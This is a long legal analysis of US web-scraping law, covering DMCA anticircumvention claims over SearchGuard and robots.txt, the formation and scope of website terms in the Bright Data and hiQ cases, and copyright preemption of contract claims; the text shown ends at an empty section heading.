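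Under the statute, a measure effectively controls access to a work if, in its ordinary operation, it requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A password is the obvious example. Circumventing a measure means descrambling, decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without that authority.

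The section is attractive to a company in Reddit's position for several reasons. It allows "any person injured" by a violation to sue, wording that is not limited to copyright owners. The plaintiff need not show that a server slowed down. Fair use is also less of a threat, at least in New York, because the Second Circuit held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that it does not excuse circumvention. The federal appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention must have some connection with copyright infringement.

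Statutory damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so the totals become absurd at the scale of automated scraping. In its own suit over SearchGuard, Google accused SerpApi of making hundreds of millions of fake queries a day. SerpApi calculated that even the minimum award would be $7.06 trillion on Google's figures, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

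### Robots.txt is not a barrier

Ziff Davis also sued OpenAI under section 1201. Its websites used robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site automated visitors should avoid. The company alleged in its complaint that the file included an instruction for GPTBot to stay away and that OpenAI ignored it.

Judge Stein dismissed this claim as well. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to the lawn. A crawler needs no password or special process to load a page that the file covers and can simply disregard the request. For the same reason, he held that OpenAI had not circumvented anything, since circumvention means disabling a barrier.

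Ziff Davis pointed to *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), in which a Pennsylvania court had treated a robots.txt file as an access control. But in that case the file did keep users from seeing the page, because the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, followed it and blocked them. The Pennsylvania court had also warned against treating its conclusion as a general rule.

Ziff Davis then added allegations that reputable companies build their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use the file against GPTBot. It also alleged that OpenAI reconfigured the crawler to get past the file after employees found that obeying it hindered their work.

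These facts make OpenAI look worse, but they did not change the result, and the judge called the amendment "futile". In the December 18 ruling, which Sookman reproduces, the judge reasoned that the file works only if the crawler's maker decides to heed it. A company that obeys a request and later stops has changed its mind, which does not make the file any more of a barrier than before.

### SearchGuard as a barrier

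When a query arrives from a source Google does not recognise, SearchGuard sends a small program, called a challenge, for the browser to run. An ordinary browser returns the right information without its user noticing. An automated system usually cannot, so SearchGuard refuses it the page. The main difference between the two New York rulings is that a simple crawler that takes no special steps will get past robots.txt but not SearchGuard.

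The defendants argued that SearchGuard could not "control access" to pages that anyone with a browser could read. Judge Engelmayer disagreed. He thought a barrier could control access even if it stopped only some visitors, and compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only a house's residents.

His decision is in some tension with *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which the Ninth Circuit treated public pages as having no gate. But the Ninth Circuit was interpreting "without authorization" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while section 1201 has its own definition of an access control, and a test that a browser must pass fits that definition fairly well. A scraper may thus avoid liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for accessing a public page and still face a claim under section 1201 if it defeats a test for robots to reach that page.

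The judge dismissed Reddit's claim under section 1201(b) after finding that SearchGuard controls access. SearchGuard limits who receives a results page but does not stop recipients from copying it.

SerpApi's alleged methods included proxies and false user-agent strings, which the judge thought could amount to circumvention. He also held that Perplexity itself might have circumvented SearchGuard, because it allegedly set the search parameters and ran the queries. By that reasoning, an AI company that sends its own queries through a scraper's tool may be liable alongside the scraper. A company that only buys a finished dataset has a better argument that someone else did the circumventing.

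Reddit also had to show that SearchGuard protected copyrighted works. SerpApi argued that search snippets are too short to be protected, but the judge said the rule against protecting short phrases is meant for names, titles and slogans. He found it plausible that at least some of the excerpts, which ran to several sentences, were creative enough for copyright.

The harder objection was about ownership. In *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (Techdirt, 2025), Mike Masnick pointed out that users own the posts and that the barrier belonged to Google, which was not a party to the case. He sees tools that extract search results as a normal part of an open web and fears that a win for Reddit would close much of it.

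Reddit's legal answers satisfied the judge at this stage. Reddit had written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself, so it owned some of the material. It also said that the tool let Perplexity avoid paying for a licence like those other AI companies had bought, and undermined Reddit's promise that users can delete what they post. Masnick's worry about the open web does not depend on these points and remains a reason to want a narrow reading of the statute.

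On the remaining question of authority, Perplexity (2026) had argued that neither Reddit nor its users had any say over SearchGuard, which Google designed and runs. The judge looked at what users grant Reddit in its user agreement and at what Reddit's agreement with Google requires. He held that copyright owners need not approve a particular system, provided they have broadly authorised measures to control access. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*, he thought it impractical to expect companies to rewrite their licences for every new security method.

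### Google's own case against SerpApi

Google had sued SerpApi over the same system in December 2025. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint on July 20, 2026, eleven days before the Reddit ruling.

She accepted much of Google's argument. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that she thought Google was entitled to sue and found that it had adequately alleged circumvention. Google alleged that SerpApi disguised its queries as human ones and passed the result of a solved challenge to browsers that hadn't solved it. She also held that a company can break the ban on trafficking by providing a circumvention service, even if it doesn't sell one.

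Google had described its results pages as compilations of public information, often with a Knowledge Panel (a box of facts and pictures) that "may contain some copyrighted content". The judge held that SearchGuard does not control access to a copyrighted work when a results page contains no copyrighted content, and she dismissed that part of the case for good. For pages with licensed material in a Knowledge Panel, she held that Google had not alleged facts showing that the owners had authorised SearchGuard, and she let it try again.

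Google could have tried to show that its results pages are full of protected text, but that argument would have been awkward for a company that collects the text from other people's websites. Meredith Rose of the nonprofit Public Knowledge told Ars Technica that Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner", Novaknown reports.

In August Google responded by citing four sources of authority. It said an unnamed licensing partner required it to guard content against unauthorised access, and an unnamed content provider required it to prevent downloads. The other two were its agreement with Reddit and its own Privacy Policy.

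In its reply, SerpApi (2026) complained that Google had not shown the judge the wording of any of the three agreements. It argued that a duty to prevent unauthorised access might only require Google to protect its internal servers from hackers, and that a ban on downloads could hardly mean what Google said, since any visitor can save a picture from a results page. SerpApi also noted that Google's only examples of licensed content were photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays, and that the Babe Ruth photograph, from 1921, was in the public domain.

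On November 9 the judge dismissed the amended complaint, finding none of the four sources sufficient. She gave Google until November 30 to amend it again. If Google did not, the dismissal would become final. She did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful, as Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*.

In July, the Google and Reddit rulings were fairly easy to reconcile. Judge Engelmayer wrote that his decision did not conflict with the California one, because Google had alleged only that it had licences, whereas Reddit had described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google. The November ruling makes the two cases harder to reconcile, because by then Google was relying on the same agreement. What each company told the court may partly explain the difference. Reddit could trace permission from its users to itself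 and then to Google. According to SerpApi, Google had quoted Reddit's description of the agreement from the New York complaint and had cited nothing in which Reddit's users authorised access controls.

### Other barriers, and whose permission counts

Litigants are making similar arguments about YouTube, which uses a "rolling cipher" to hide the location of its video and audio files. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* lists two 2026 rulings, one in New York and one in California, in which courts found allegations about the cipher sufficient for a section 1201 claim. In August 2026, Judge Saylor (2026) let record companies add such a claim to their case against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. Suno had objected that the cipher only prevents copying, since anyone can play the videos. If a court eventually agrees, the claim will fail, because section 1201 does not forbid a user to circumvent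 a copy control.

The record companies own the recordings they are suing over, so, unlike Google, they have no difficulty finding an owner who authorised the barrier. YouTube creators have brought similar suits against Nvidia, Snap and Meta, according to ZwillGen. By early 2026 the Second Circuit had heard argument in *Yout v. RIAA*, a case about what counts as an access control. Its decision would bind the New York judges, who have so far had to decide that question themselves.

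Platforms that don't own their content can use their licences to prepare to bring a DMCA anticircumvention claim. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* suggests that a business will be in a stronger position if its licences specify who may use the data and who may deploy technology to protect it. Users of a platform like Reddit license their posts to it through its terms of service. A clause there authorising access controls could help the platform sue a scraper that never accepted the terms.

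## Who is bound by website terms, and what the terms cover

A website that sues a scraper for breach of contract must show that the scraper agreed to its terms and that the terms forbid what the scraper did. Most of the law on agreement comes from disputes between companies and their customers, and courts have become reluctant to bind customers who never noticed the terms. These rulings help commercial scrapers much less. Bright Data failed to persuade a judge that it had no contract with X, but it defeated Meta's contract claim in 2024 because Meta's terms did not cover logged-out scraping.

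### How a website forms a contract

Online contracts follow the same rules as other contracts. Each side must show the other that it agrees, in words or by conduct. Clickwrap terms are rarely hard to enforce, because ticking a box marked "I agree" shows agreement even if the person has not read the terms. Browsewrap terms, which claim to bind anyone who uses the site, are harder to enforce because people often use a site without knowing that it has terms.

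In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit explained when using a website can be enough to accept its terms. Register.com registered internet domain names and let anyone look up who owned one. Verio, which sold web services, used a robot to collect new owners' details every day so that it could market to them. Each result came with a notice that anyone making a query agreed not to use the data for mass marketing. Verio objected that it saw the notice only after it had the data. The court thought this might excuse someone who made a single query, but Verio came back daily and admitted that it knew the terms. The judges compared it to a person who takes an apple from a roadside stand and sees the price only as he leaves, who may have an excuse on the first day but not if he keeps coming back.

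Browsewrap usually fails without that knowledge. Kevin Nguyen sued Barnes & Noble for cancelling his online order of two discounted tablets. The bookseller argued that he had to go to arbitration instead of court, under terms linked at the foot of every page of its website. The Ninth Circuit held in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014) that a link to the terms, even one close to the buttons a customer must click, does not bind a customer who has no other reason to know of them.

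*Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) set the test that courts in the Ninth Circuit now use. A website that can't prove the customer actually knew of its terms must show that it gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and that the customer did something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously showed agreement. The websites in that case failed this test because their notice was in tiny grey type on a page with a large green button.

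Many sites now use a type of agreement that falls between clickwrap and browsewrap. *Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), an article on the California cases, calls it a sign-in wrap, in which signing up for a service indicates agreement to its terms. The Ninth Circuit has made sign-in wraps harder to enforce. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a customer buying fitness classes saw a notice that began "By signing up you agree", but the button read "Continue". The court held that clicking the button did not clearly signal agreement.

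Two months later, in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled for people who had paid up to $5 to ask an expert a question and were unexpectedly enrolled in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. The court said that a website must explicitly tell users which action counts as agreement. The court also considers the type of transaction, because someone who registers an account or enters a credit card number has more reason to expect terms. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the opinion, wrote separately that he thought earlier cases were wrong to require an explicit warning.

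Judge Bybee, dissenting in *Chabolla*, predicted that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results" (quoted in Goldman's *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases*). The 2026 rulings fit his prediction fairly well. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), a divided Eleventh Circuit refused to hold a customer to an arbitration agreement because the link to the terms sat beneath two large red buttons (Goldman, *11th Circuit Rejects TOS Formation*). But the Sixth Circuit held a Rocket Mortgage customer to one (Proskauer, *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context*, 2026). A California appeals court enforced the app terms of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, against an injured employee because the app had made clear that continuing meant agreeing (LCW, *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice*, 2026).

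AI developers can also lose disputes over whether their terms bind users. In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to apply the terms of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to a user who had opened an account and used it repeatedly. The sign-up screen showed the notice of the terms below a line for people who already had accounts, and the judge thought a new user would stop reading at that line. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, considers the design clearly deficient but easy to fix.

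### Why these rules do little for a professional scraper

The companies in the consumer cases could not show that the customer actually knew the terms, so they had to defend the design of their pages. A website suing a scraper can often prove that the scraper knew its terms.

X's first contract with Bright Data was a clickwrap agreement. Bright Data accepted X's terms when it registered the account @bright_data, as early as February 2016, and it used the account to promote its products. It told the court that it had since closed the account, that this ended the contract, and that it had not agreed to a new one by continuing to scrape. X disputed that the account was closed.

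In May 2024 the Northern District of California held that this made no difference. Judge Alsup accepted that the *Berman* test should protect many people from entering into enforceable contracts with X, but said it could not protect Bright Data, a sophisticated party "with actual knowledge of the Terms at all relevant times". Bright Data knew that the terms prohibited scraping and selling data but kept doing both. Even if closing the account had ended the clickwrap contract, scraping with that knowledge formed a browsewrap one.

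Few professional scrapers could plausibly deny for long that they knew about a site's terms. Engineers have to study a website's pages and defences to build a tool for it, and somebody usually asks whether the site allows scraping. A platform can also notify a scraper directly by sending a letter that quotes its terms, as Meta did to Bright Data in November 2022.

The recipient might write back to refuse. Bright Data's chief executive told Meta that the company "affirmatively rejects and has not consented to any agreement" to Meta's terms. This looks like a good answer, since a contract needs both sides to agree. Under the court's reasoning in *Register.com*, however, someone who takes a benefit knowing that the owner offers it only on certain conditions accepts those conditions by taking it. That reasoning is more convincing for something the owner hands over on request than for a page shown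 to everyone, since a scraper of such a page can say that it took only what the site gives away without asking for any promise.

Neither Bright Data case settles the point. Judge Alsup did not discuss a written refusal of this kind, and his ruling does not bind other judges. Judge Edward Chen, who decided Meta's case, said the refusal could at most affect the future, and ruled for Bright Data on another ground.

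### Meta v. Bright Data

Meta sued Bright Data in January 2023 for breach of contract and tortious interference. Bright Data had advertised itself through Facebook and Instagram accounts, and conceded that Meta's terms bound it while it had the accounts. It said it had not broken the terms, because it scraped only what people could see without logging in. Both companies asked for summary judgment on the contract claim, and the Northern District of California granted it to Bright Data in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024).

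Meta first tried to show that Bright Data had scraped pages behind a login, but found no direct evidence in its own computer records or in what it had obtained from Bright Data in the lawsuit. It pointed to the scale of the business, including an Instagram dataset of 615 million records on sale for $860,000, and to an occasion when Bright Data supplied data that was not public at the time. Judge Chen said the data could have been public when Bright Data collected it. Meta also had evidence that Bright Data got past its CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that screen out robots. The judge thought this was quite different from getting past a password, because any human visitor could see the pages behind the puzzle.

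The case then depended on the meaning of "use". Facebook's terms governed "your use" of Facebook, and Meta argued that anyone who visits the site uses it, because each visit sends a request to Meta's servers. The clauses against automated collection and the sale of data gave Meta some support, since they did not mention accounts. Bright Data argued that only logged-in account holders use Facebook. Judge Chen found both readings reasonable but preferred Bright Data's.

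He noted that people without accounts never saw the terms, which Meta linked only on its sign-up screens. Many of the promises in the relevant section, such as not sharing a password, made sense only for account holders. On its help pages, Meta told people they had to create an account "in order to use Facebook". Perhaps most damaging, the 2009 terms had applied to anyone who accessed the site, "whether or not you are a registered member of Facebook", and Meta had since removed those words. The judge resolved any remaining doubt against Meta because it had drafted the contract and its users had no power to change it.

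Meta also relied on a survival clause, which kept parts of Facebook's terms, including the scraping ban, "in place" after an account closed. Meta feared that a scraper could otherwise open an account, collect data and avoid liability by closing it. Judge Chen thought that even a narrow reading of the clause prevented this, because Meta could still sue over what a user did before leaving and over later sales of data wrongly collected before then. On Meta's reading, someone who had an account for a few minutes would be barred from scraping Facebook for life, while people who had never joined could still scrape it. Instagram's terms had no survival clause.

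### LinkedIn's contract claim against hiQ

The law firm Quinn Emanuel cautions that the Meta ruling analysed only Meta's terms and should not be applied to all websites. Judge Chen, who also decided the Meta case, had reached a different result on LinkedIn's terms in November 2022.

LinkedIn had a contract claim against hiQ in addition to its argument under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's User Agreement when it ran advertisements and bought subscriptions, and it had known since at least 2015 that the agreement prohibited scraping. By the time of the Northern District of California's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), hiQ did not dispute that it had a contract but argued that the contract was unclear.

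LinkedIn warned members in the agreement that other people could "see, copy and use" what they shared, and hiQ said this was inconsistent with a ban on scraping. Judge Chen disagreed, because the warning did not give anyone permission to copy profiles with software that the agreement prohibited.

hiQ also relied on LinkedIn's behaviour. In an internal email, an employee had written that LinkedIn generally did not pursue people who scraped public profiles, and LinkedIn had scraped its competitors' websites. The judge held that such evidence can help to interpret an unclear clause but cannot contradict a clear one.

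He therefore found that hiQ had broken the agreement. But he did not give LinkedIn judgment on the scraping, because a jury might decide that LinkedIn had known of it for years and given up its right to object. LinkedIn did win on a separate breach. hiQ had hired contractors to check people's identities on LinkedIn while logged in, and had told them to create fake accounts when LinkedIn restricted their real ones. The judge held hiQ responsible because it had controlled how the contractors logged in, which made them its agents. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) describes the companies' December 2022 settlement.

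Bright Data and hiQ both scraped public pages, but differences in the terms and in the companies' arguments help explain their different results. Under LinkedIn's agreement, a person entered the contract by "accessing or using our services," and LinkedIn meant it to govern visitors as well as members. Meta had deleted similar wording from Facebook's terms. hiQ also did not make the argument that later worked for Bright Data, that the agreement did not cover scraping while logged out.

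### How platforms word their terms

Platforms have good reason to write terms that mention visitors and access. X's terms of September 2023 did both. X said that they applied to everyone who viewed its website, with or without an account. They prohibited scraping without X's written consent, and separately prohibited access by any means other than X's "published interfaces". A scraper that found a loophole in one ban would probably break the other. LinkedIn's agreement in the hiQ case also had overlapping bans on copying profiles, using "bots or other automated methods" and creating a false identity. Reddit's User Agreement also forbids scraping, according to ZwillGen's *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026).

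Broad wording determines what website terms cover, but it does not make anyone agree to them. A clause applying the terms to visitors does not bind a visitor who never learns of them, because that visitor has not accepted the clause either.

Scrapers can also object that a very broad ban covers everyone who uses the site. LinkedIn prohibited copying profiles through "any" technology. Because an ordinary browser receives a copy of each page it displays, hiQ argued that the ban would cover ordinary browsing and so be too unfair to enforce. Judge Chen answered that no reasonable user would think LinkedIn had banned ordinary use of its service, and that hiQ had done far more than visit the site.

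Platforms have begun to write clauses against companies that help scrapers. X made it a breach to "facilitate or assist others in violating these Terms", including by distributing products that enable violations. X added this clause after suing Bright Data, then tried to use it in the same case. Judge Alsup refused to allow this because neither he nor X had found a case in which a party was allowed to rewrite a contract midway through a lawsuit about it.

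A platform that reserves the right to change its terms without notice risks making some of them unenforceable. In *Trimble v. Entrata* (2026), a rent-payment website's terms bound tenants to whatever version was in force on the day they visited, and the company could change that version at any time without notice. Applying Maryland law, the Fourth Circuit majority held that the arbitration clause did not commit the company to anything, because the company could escape its promise whenever it liked. Goldman calls such clauses toxic for the whole agreement. A platform that wants a new scraping ban to bind its existing members would do better to ask them to accept it.

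### Privity and tortious interference

Privity matters in the data trade because the company that wants the data is often not the one that scrapes it. Some of Bright Data's customers use its proxies or software and choose which pages to search. Others describe the data they want, and Bright Data collects it. Still others buy ready-made datasets. Customers who run the software themselves visit the website and may have their own contract with its operator, but someone who buys a ready-made dataset may never have seen the site. Similarly, an AI developer may have no contract with a stranger who collects outputs that one of its customers has published.

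Agency law closes part of the gap, as it did in hiQ's case. A company may have to answer for its contractors' breaches if it tells them how to log in and what to do on the site. It is less likely to have that degree of control when it only orders data and leaves the method to the seller.

A company can be liable for tortious interference even if it has no contract with the platform. Under California law, the platform must prove that it had a valid contract with a third party, that the defendant knew of the contract and intended to disrupt it, that a breach or disruption followed, and that this caused damage.

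X brought this claim over Bright Data's sale of scraping tools, some of which Bright Data had designed and marketed specifically for scraping X. Bright Data objected that X had not shown that any customers were bound by X's terms. The Northern District of California thought it reasonable to infer that some were, since a business trying to improve its presence on X would probably have an account there. X could hardly be expected to name them, because Bright Data kept its customers' identities secret. The inference was enough to plead a breach, but X had not adequately pleaded the damage that the claim also requires.

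After Judge Chen's ruling, Meta's only remaining claim was tortious interference, which depended on the underlying contract. As he read Facebook's terms, a customer who used Bright Data's tools on Facebook while logged out would not have broken them, so Bright Data would have had no breach to induce. Meta would have needed customers who scraped while logged in, but Bright Data said that its services had nowhere to enter a Meta login.

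A clause against assisting scrapers avoids some of these problems, because the platform can sue the toolmaker for breaching the toolmaker's own agreement with it. The clause works only if the toolmaker has agreed to the terms. The platform must rely on tortious interference instead if the toolmaker has no account and no proven knowledge of the terms.

### Four companies and one website

Suppose a California website publishes restaurant reviews that anyone can read. Its terms, linked at the foot of each page, apply to anyone "accessing or using" the site, and forbid scraping and the sale of scraped data. People who open an account must tick a box to accept the terms.

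A market-research firm that opens an account on a review site and ticks the box accepting the site's terms is bound by them when it scrapes the reviews. Logging out before scraping would not help if the terms cover access as well as use, but it might if they cover only use, as Facebook's did. If the firm closes its account and keeps scraping, a judge who follows the X ruling will hold that it is still bound because it knows what the terms forbid.

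A data seller has no account and scrapes the same public pages. The website sends the seller a letter quoting the ban, and the seller ignores it. On Judge Alsup's reasoning, the seller is bound once it continues scraping with knowledge of the terms. To recover for anything the seller did before the letter arrived, the website would need other evidence that the seller knew of the terms. A letter that demanded an end to the scraping without mentioning any terms would be weaker evidence of a contract. If the seller had written back to reject the terms, it could make the argument that Judge Chen left undecided.

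If an AI developer's crawler finds the site by following links and nobody at the developer has read the site's terms, the developer is probably not bound. A link at the foot of a page did not bind Nguyen, and requesting a page does not unambiguously show agreement. The crawler may well have downloaded the terms along with the reviews, but it would be hard to argue that the company knew the contents of terms that none of its staff had opened. The developer loses this protection once someone there reads the terms, so the website's lawyers would look for evidence like the 2015 email in which hiQ's chief executive received an extract from LinkedIn's agreement.

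Finally, an advertising agency buys the data seller's finished dataset. The agency has made no promise to the website, so the privity requirement protects it from a contract claim. A tortious interference claim would also be weak, because the seller had already broken the terms before the agency got involved. The agency would face greater risk if it had commissioned the scraping while knowing that the seller was bound by the terms. It could also be liable for its own breach if it had an account with a website whose terms forbid members to buy scraped data. Facebook's terms included such a ban in the Meta case, but Judge Chen read it as not covering public data collected while logged out.

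## When copyright law overrides a contract claim

A website can prove that a scraper accepted and broke its terms and still lose because copyright law preempts the claim. American courts disagree about when that happens. Several federal appeals courts have held that section 301 of the Copyright Act does not preempt ordinary contract claims, but the Second Circuit held in 2022 that it preempted a website's claim over copied song lyrics. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Judge Alsup relied instead on conflict preemption, holding that X could not enforce its ban on copying public posts because the ban obstructed the purposes of the Copyright Act.

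### ProCD v. Zeidenberg

ProCD spent more than $10 million combining listings from over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold on CD-ROM. Businesses, which used the listings to find customers, paid more than the general public, who could buy a set of discs for about $150. ProCD included a licence with the cheaper version to keep businesses from using it. The licence allowed only non-commercial use and appeared on the screen every time the program ran. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version and formed a company that sold the listings online for less than ProCD's commercial price.

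In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, assumed that copyright did not protect ProCD's listings. ProCD therefore needed its licence, which the trial judge had held that section 301 preempted. Judge Easterbrook agreed that the listings came within the subject matter of copyright, but concluded that ProCD's rights under the licence were not equivalent to a copyright owner's.

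Judge Easterbrook wrote in ProCD v. Zeidenberg that a copyright is "a right against the world", because it restricts people who have never dealt with the owner, while contracts "generally affect only their parties". Someone who found one of ProCD's discs in the street could resell the listings without breaching a contract.

Judge Easterbrook thought the trial judge's approach would invalidate many ordinary contracts. A customer who rents a film on tape promises to return it in two days, and nobody thinks copyright law lets the customer keep it. A law student with a cheap subscription to the legal database LEXIS can't resell access to a law firm, even though the documents in it are in the public domain.

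He also pointed out that the licence took nothing away from the public. Anyone could still copy the 3,000 telephone books and build a rival database, as some of ProCD's competitors had done. The licence might have spread the listings more widely, because ProCD could charge the public a low price only if it could stop businesses from buying at that price.

The opinion did not exempt every contract from preemption. Judge Easterbrook thought it "prudent to refrain" from such a rule because he could not foresee every way people might use contracts, and he accepted that some could interfere with national objectives.

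The weakest part of Judge Easterbrook's reasoning in ProCD v. Zeidenberg is the claim that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the parties to it. ProCD put the same licence in every box, so nobody could get the listings from ProCD without accepting it. Thomas Field came to agree with the court that copyright law did not preempt the licence, but he found the distinction unsatisfactory when a contract binds every potential buyer.

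### ML Genius v. Google

Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It alleged that a company called LyricFind copied the transcriptions and licensed them to Google, which showed them in search results, and that fewer people visited Genius as a result. Like X, Genius did not own the material, which it displayed under a licence from music publishers.

Genius sued both companies in a New York state court for breach of its terms of service, among other things. The companies moved the case to federal court, where the trial judge dismissed it as preempted. On appeal, Genius argued that a contract claim requires proof of an agreement and that a contract gives rights only against the other party to it. Essentially the same argument had won in *ProCD*.

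Genius lost its contract claim against Google in the Second Circuit's *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022), usually called *ML Genius*. Genius was trying to stop the copying and display of lyrics, which a copyright owner already has the right to stop. The judges did not think that having an agreement made Genius's claim different in kind.

In *Wrench v. Taco Bell* (2001), the Sixth Circuit said that copyright law preempts a contract claim if the defendant promised only not to copy, distribute, perform or display a work. The plaintiffs avoided preemption because they alleged that Taco Bell had agreed to pay for using their idea for an advertising character. Copyright law gives nobody a right to payment for an idea, so a promise to pay for one creates a right that copyright law does not. A website could try to avoid preemption by making users promise to pay for copies instead of banning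 copying, but a court that looks at the substance of a claim rather than its form might treat the two terms the same way.

*ML Genius* has limited force as a precedent because the Second Circuit issued it as a summary order, which does not bind later courts, and confined the holding to the facts Genius had alleged. *Contractual Control over Information Goods after ML Genius v. Google* still describes the decision as important. Only a year earlier, Soocher had reported that New York courts typically allowed contract claims to proceed.

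### The Ninth Circuit and the Supreme Court

Most big platforms sue in California, where Ninth Circuit precedent is more favourable to them. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) in its case against Anthropic cites *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005). Altera made programmable chips and supplied software for designing circuits to run on them. The software's licence allowed customers to use the resulting files only with Altera's chips, but Clear Logic used customers' files to make competing chips. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law did not preempt Altera's claim that Clear Logic had induced the customers to break the licence.

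Altera's licence restricted how customers used the software's output. A ban on scraping is closer to an ordinary ban on copying, so *Altera* doesn't quite settle whether section 301 preempts it. But Guy Rub, a law professor at Ohio State University, says in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* that the Ninth Circuit's cases tend to follow *ProCD*.

In August 2022, Genius asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, giving the Court a chance to resolve the disagreement. According to Complete Music Update, Genius said that at least five appeals courts disagreed with the Second Circuit and only one agreed. The law firm White & Case wrote in *Website terms of service* that a decision for Google could end or greatly limit contract protection for much of the material online, while a decision for Genius could greatly expand it.

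The Court asked the US government for its opinion. Solicitor General Elizabeth Prelogar criticised the idea that copyright law "categorically" bars claims based on a promise not to copy, but she advised the Court not to hear the case because it was unclear that Genius had a contract to enforce. Her brief, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US Tells Supreme Court to Turn Down Google Lyric Scraping Case* (2023), called the dispute "a poor vehicle for clarifying" the law. The Court refused to hear it on June 26, 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2023). Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision, so the appeals courts remain divided.

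### Conflict preemption in X Corp. v. Bright Data

Ninth Circuit precedent made it difficult to hold that section 301 preempted X's contract claim, and Judge Alsup of the Northern District of California did not try. In his May 2024 ruling, he relied instead on a sentence from *Ryan v. Editions Ltd. West* (2015), in which the Ninth Circuit said that claims outside section 301 survive if they "are not otherwise in conflict with the Act". He reasoned that rights under a contract might not be equivalent to copyright, but that broad contract terms could still undermine copyright law.

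Rub calls this a smart way to avoid the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2024) describes the ruling as the first in which a court dismissed a contract claim because of conflict preemption.

Judge Alsup took his method from *In re Jackson* (2020), a Second Circuit case in which one rapper sued another for using his voice and name on a mixtape. The court asked how far the state-law claim would interfere with the copyright system, and whether it served a substantial interest distinct from those copyright law serves. It held that copyright law preempted the claim.

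Judge Alsup thought X's terms interfered with copyright law because they took away users' right to decide whether others could copy their posts. For example, a photographer who posts a picture on X may be happy for anyone to copy it. The Copyright Act leaves that choice to her, but X claims a contractual right to stop others from copying it. The judge contrasted this with X's removal of infringing posts at a copyright owner's request, when X acts on the owner's behalf.

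Rub thinks this conflict might seem minor, because ordinary users do not generally sell scraping licences. He considers fair use the central issue in the decision. Some of the copying by Bright Data and its customers might have been fair use and some might not, but X's terms required permission and payment in every case. Because most bans on scraping are written this way, Rub says the reasoning could be used to challenge almost all of them.

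The terms also covered material that nobody owns, such as likes, user names and short comments. Judge Alsup thought X was trying to give itself something close to ownership of this material.

On the other side of the test, the judge looked for an interest that copyright law does not already serve. Privacy could have been one, since copyright exists to encourage creative work, not to keep information private. But X had complained that scraping interfered with "X Corp.'s own sale of its data". The judge concluded that X was content for people to copy its users' posts "so long as it gets paid", which is much the same interest a copyright owner has.

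### Why standard terms mattered

Judge Alsup distinguished X's terms from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". If two companies negotiate a data licence and one gives up its right to make fair use of the data, everyone else keeps that right. X offered the same terms to the public and claimed that even people who only viewed its website had agreed to them. Alsup called this "a massive regime of adhesive terms", meaning terms that one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse.

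This argument uses *ProCD*'s own reasoning against it. Judge Easterbrook distinguished contract from copyright because a contract binds only its parties and leaves strangers free to do as they please. If nearly everyone who can see a post has accepted a ban on copying it, few strangers remain, and X's contract works much like a right against the world.

Rub adds that a negotiated contract serves an interest that copyright law does not, namely people's freedom to arrange their own affairs. He thinks the case against preemption would have been much stronger if X and Bright Data had negotiated their agreement, even if X only wanted to make money from the data.

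This part of the ruling is in some tension with what Judge Alsup said about who had agreed to the terms. If, as he accepted, many people have no contract with X under the *Berman* test, X's terms bind far fewer people than X claims. But the businesses and researchers who want to copy posts in bulk are the people most likely to know the terms, so a ban that bound only them would still keep most large collections of posts under X's control.

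X could have sought a right to exclude copiers more directly, by taking ownership of its users' posts or an exclusive licence to them, but Judge Alsup thought this would endanger its safe harbours. He wrote that X "wants it both ways", since the contract claim would have given it the main benefit of owning the posts while its users remained responsible for them.

It is uncertain how much X would risk by acquiring the copyrights in its users' posts. The judge cited no case in which a platform had lost its immunity that way. Immunity under Section 230 depends on who provided the information, and a user who signs over the copyright in a post is still the person who wrote it. The judge's conclusion does not rest entirely on this risk, though. Whatever its reasons, X had left its users the right to decide who else could copy their posts, then claimed that right for itself elsewhere in the same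 document.

### X's second attempt

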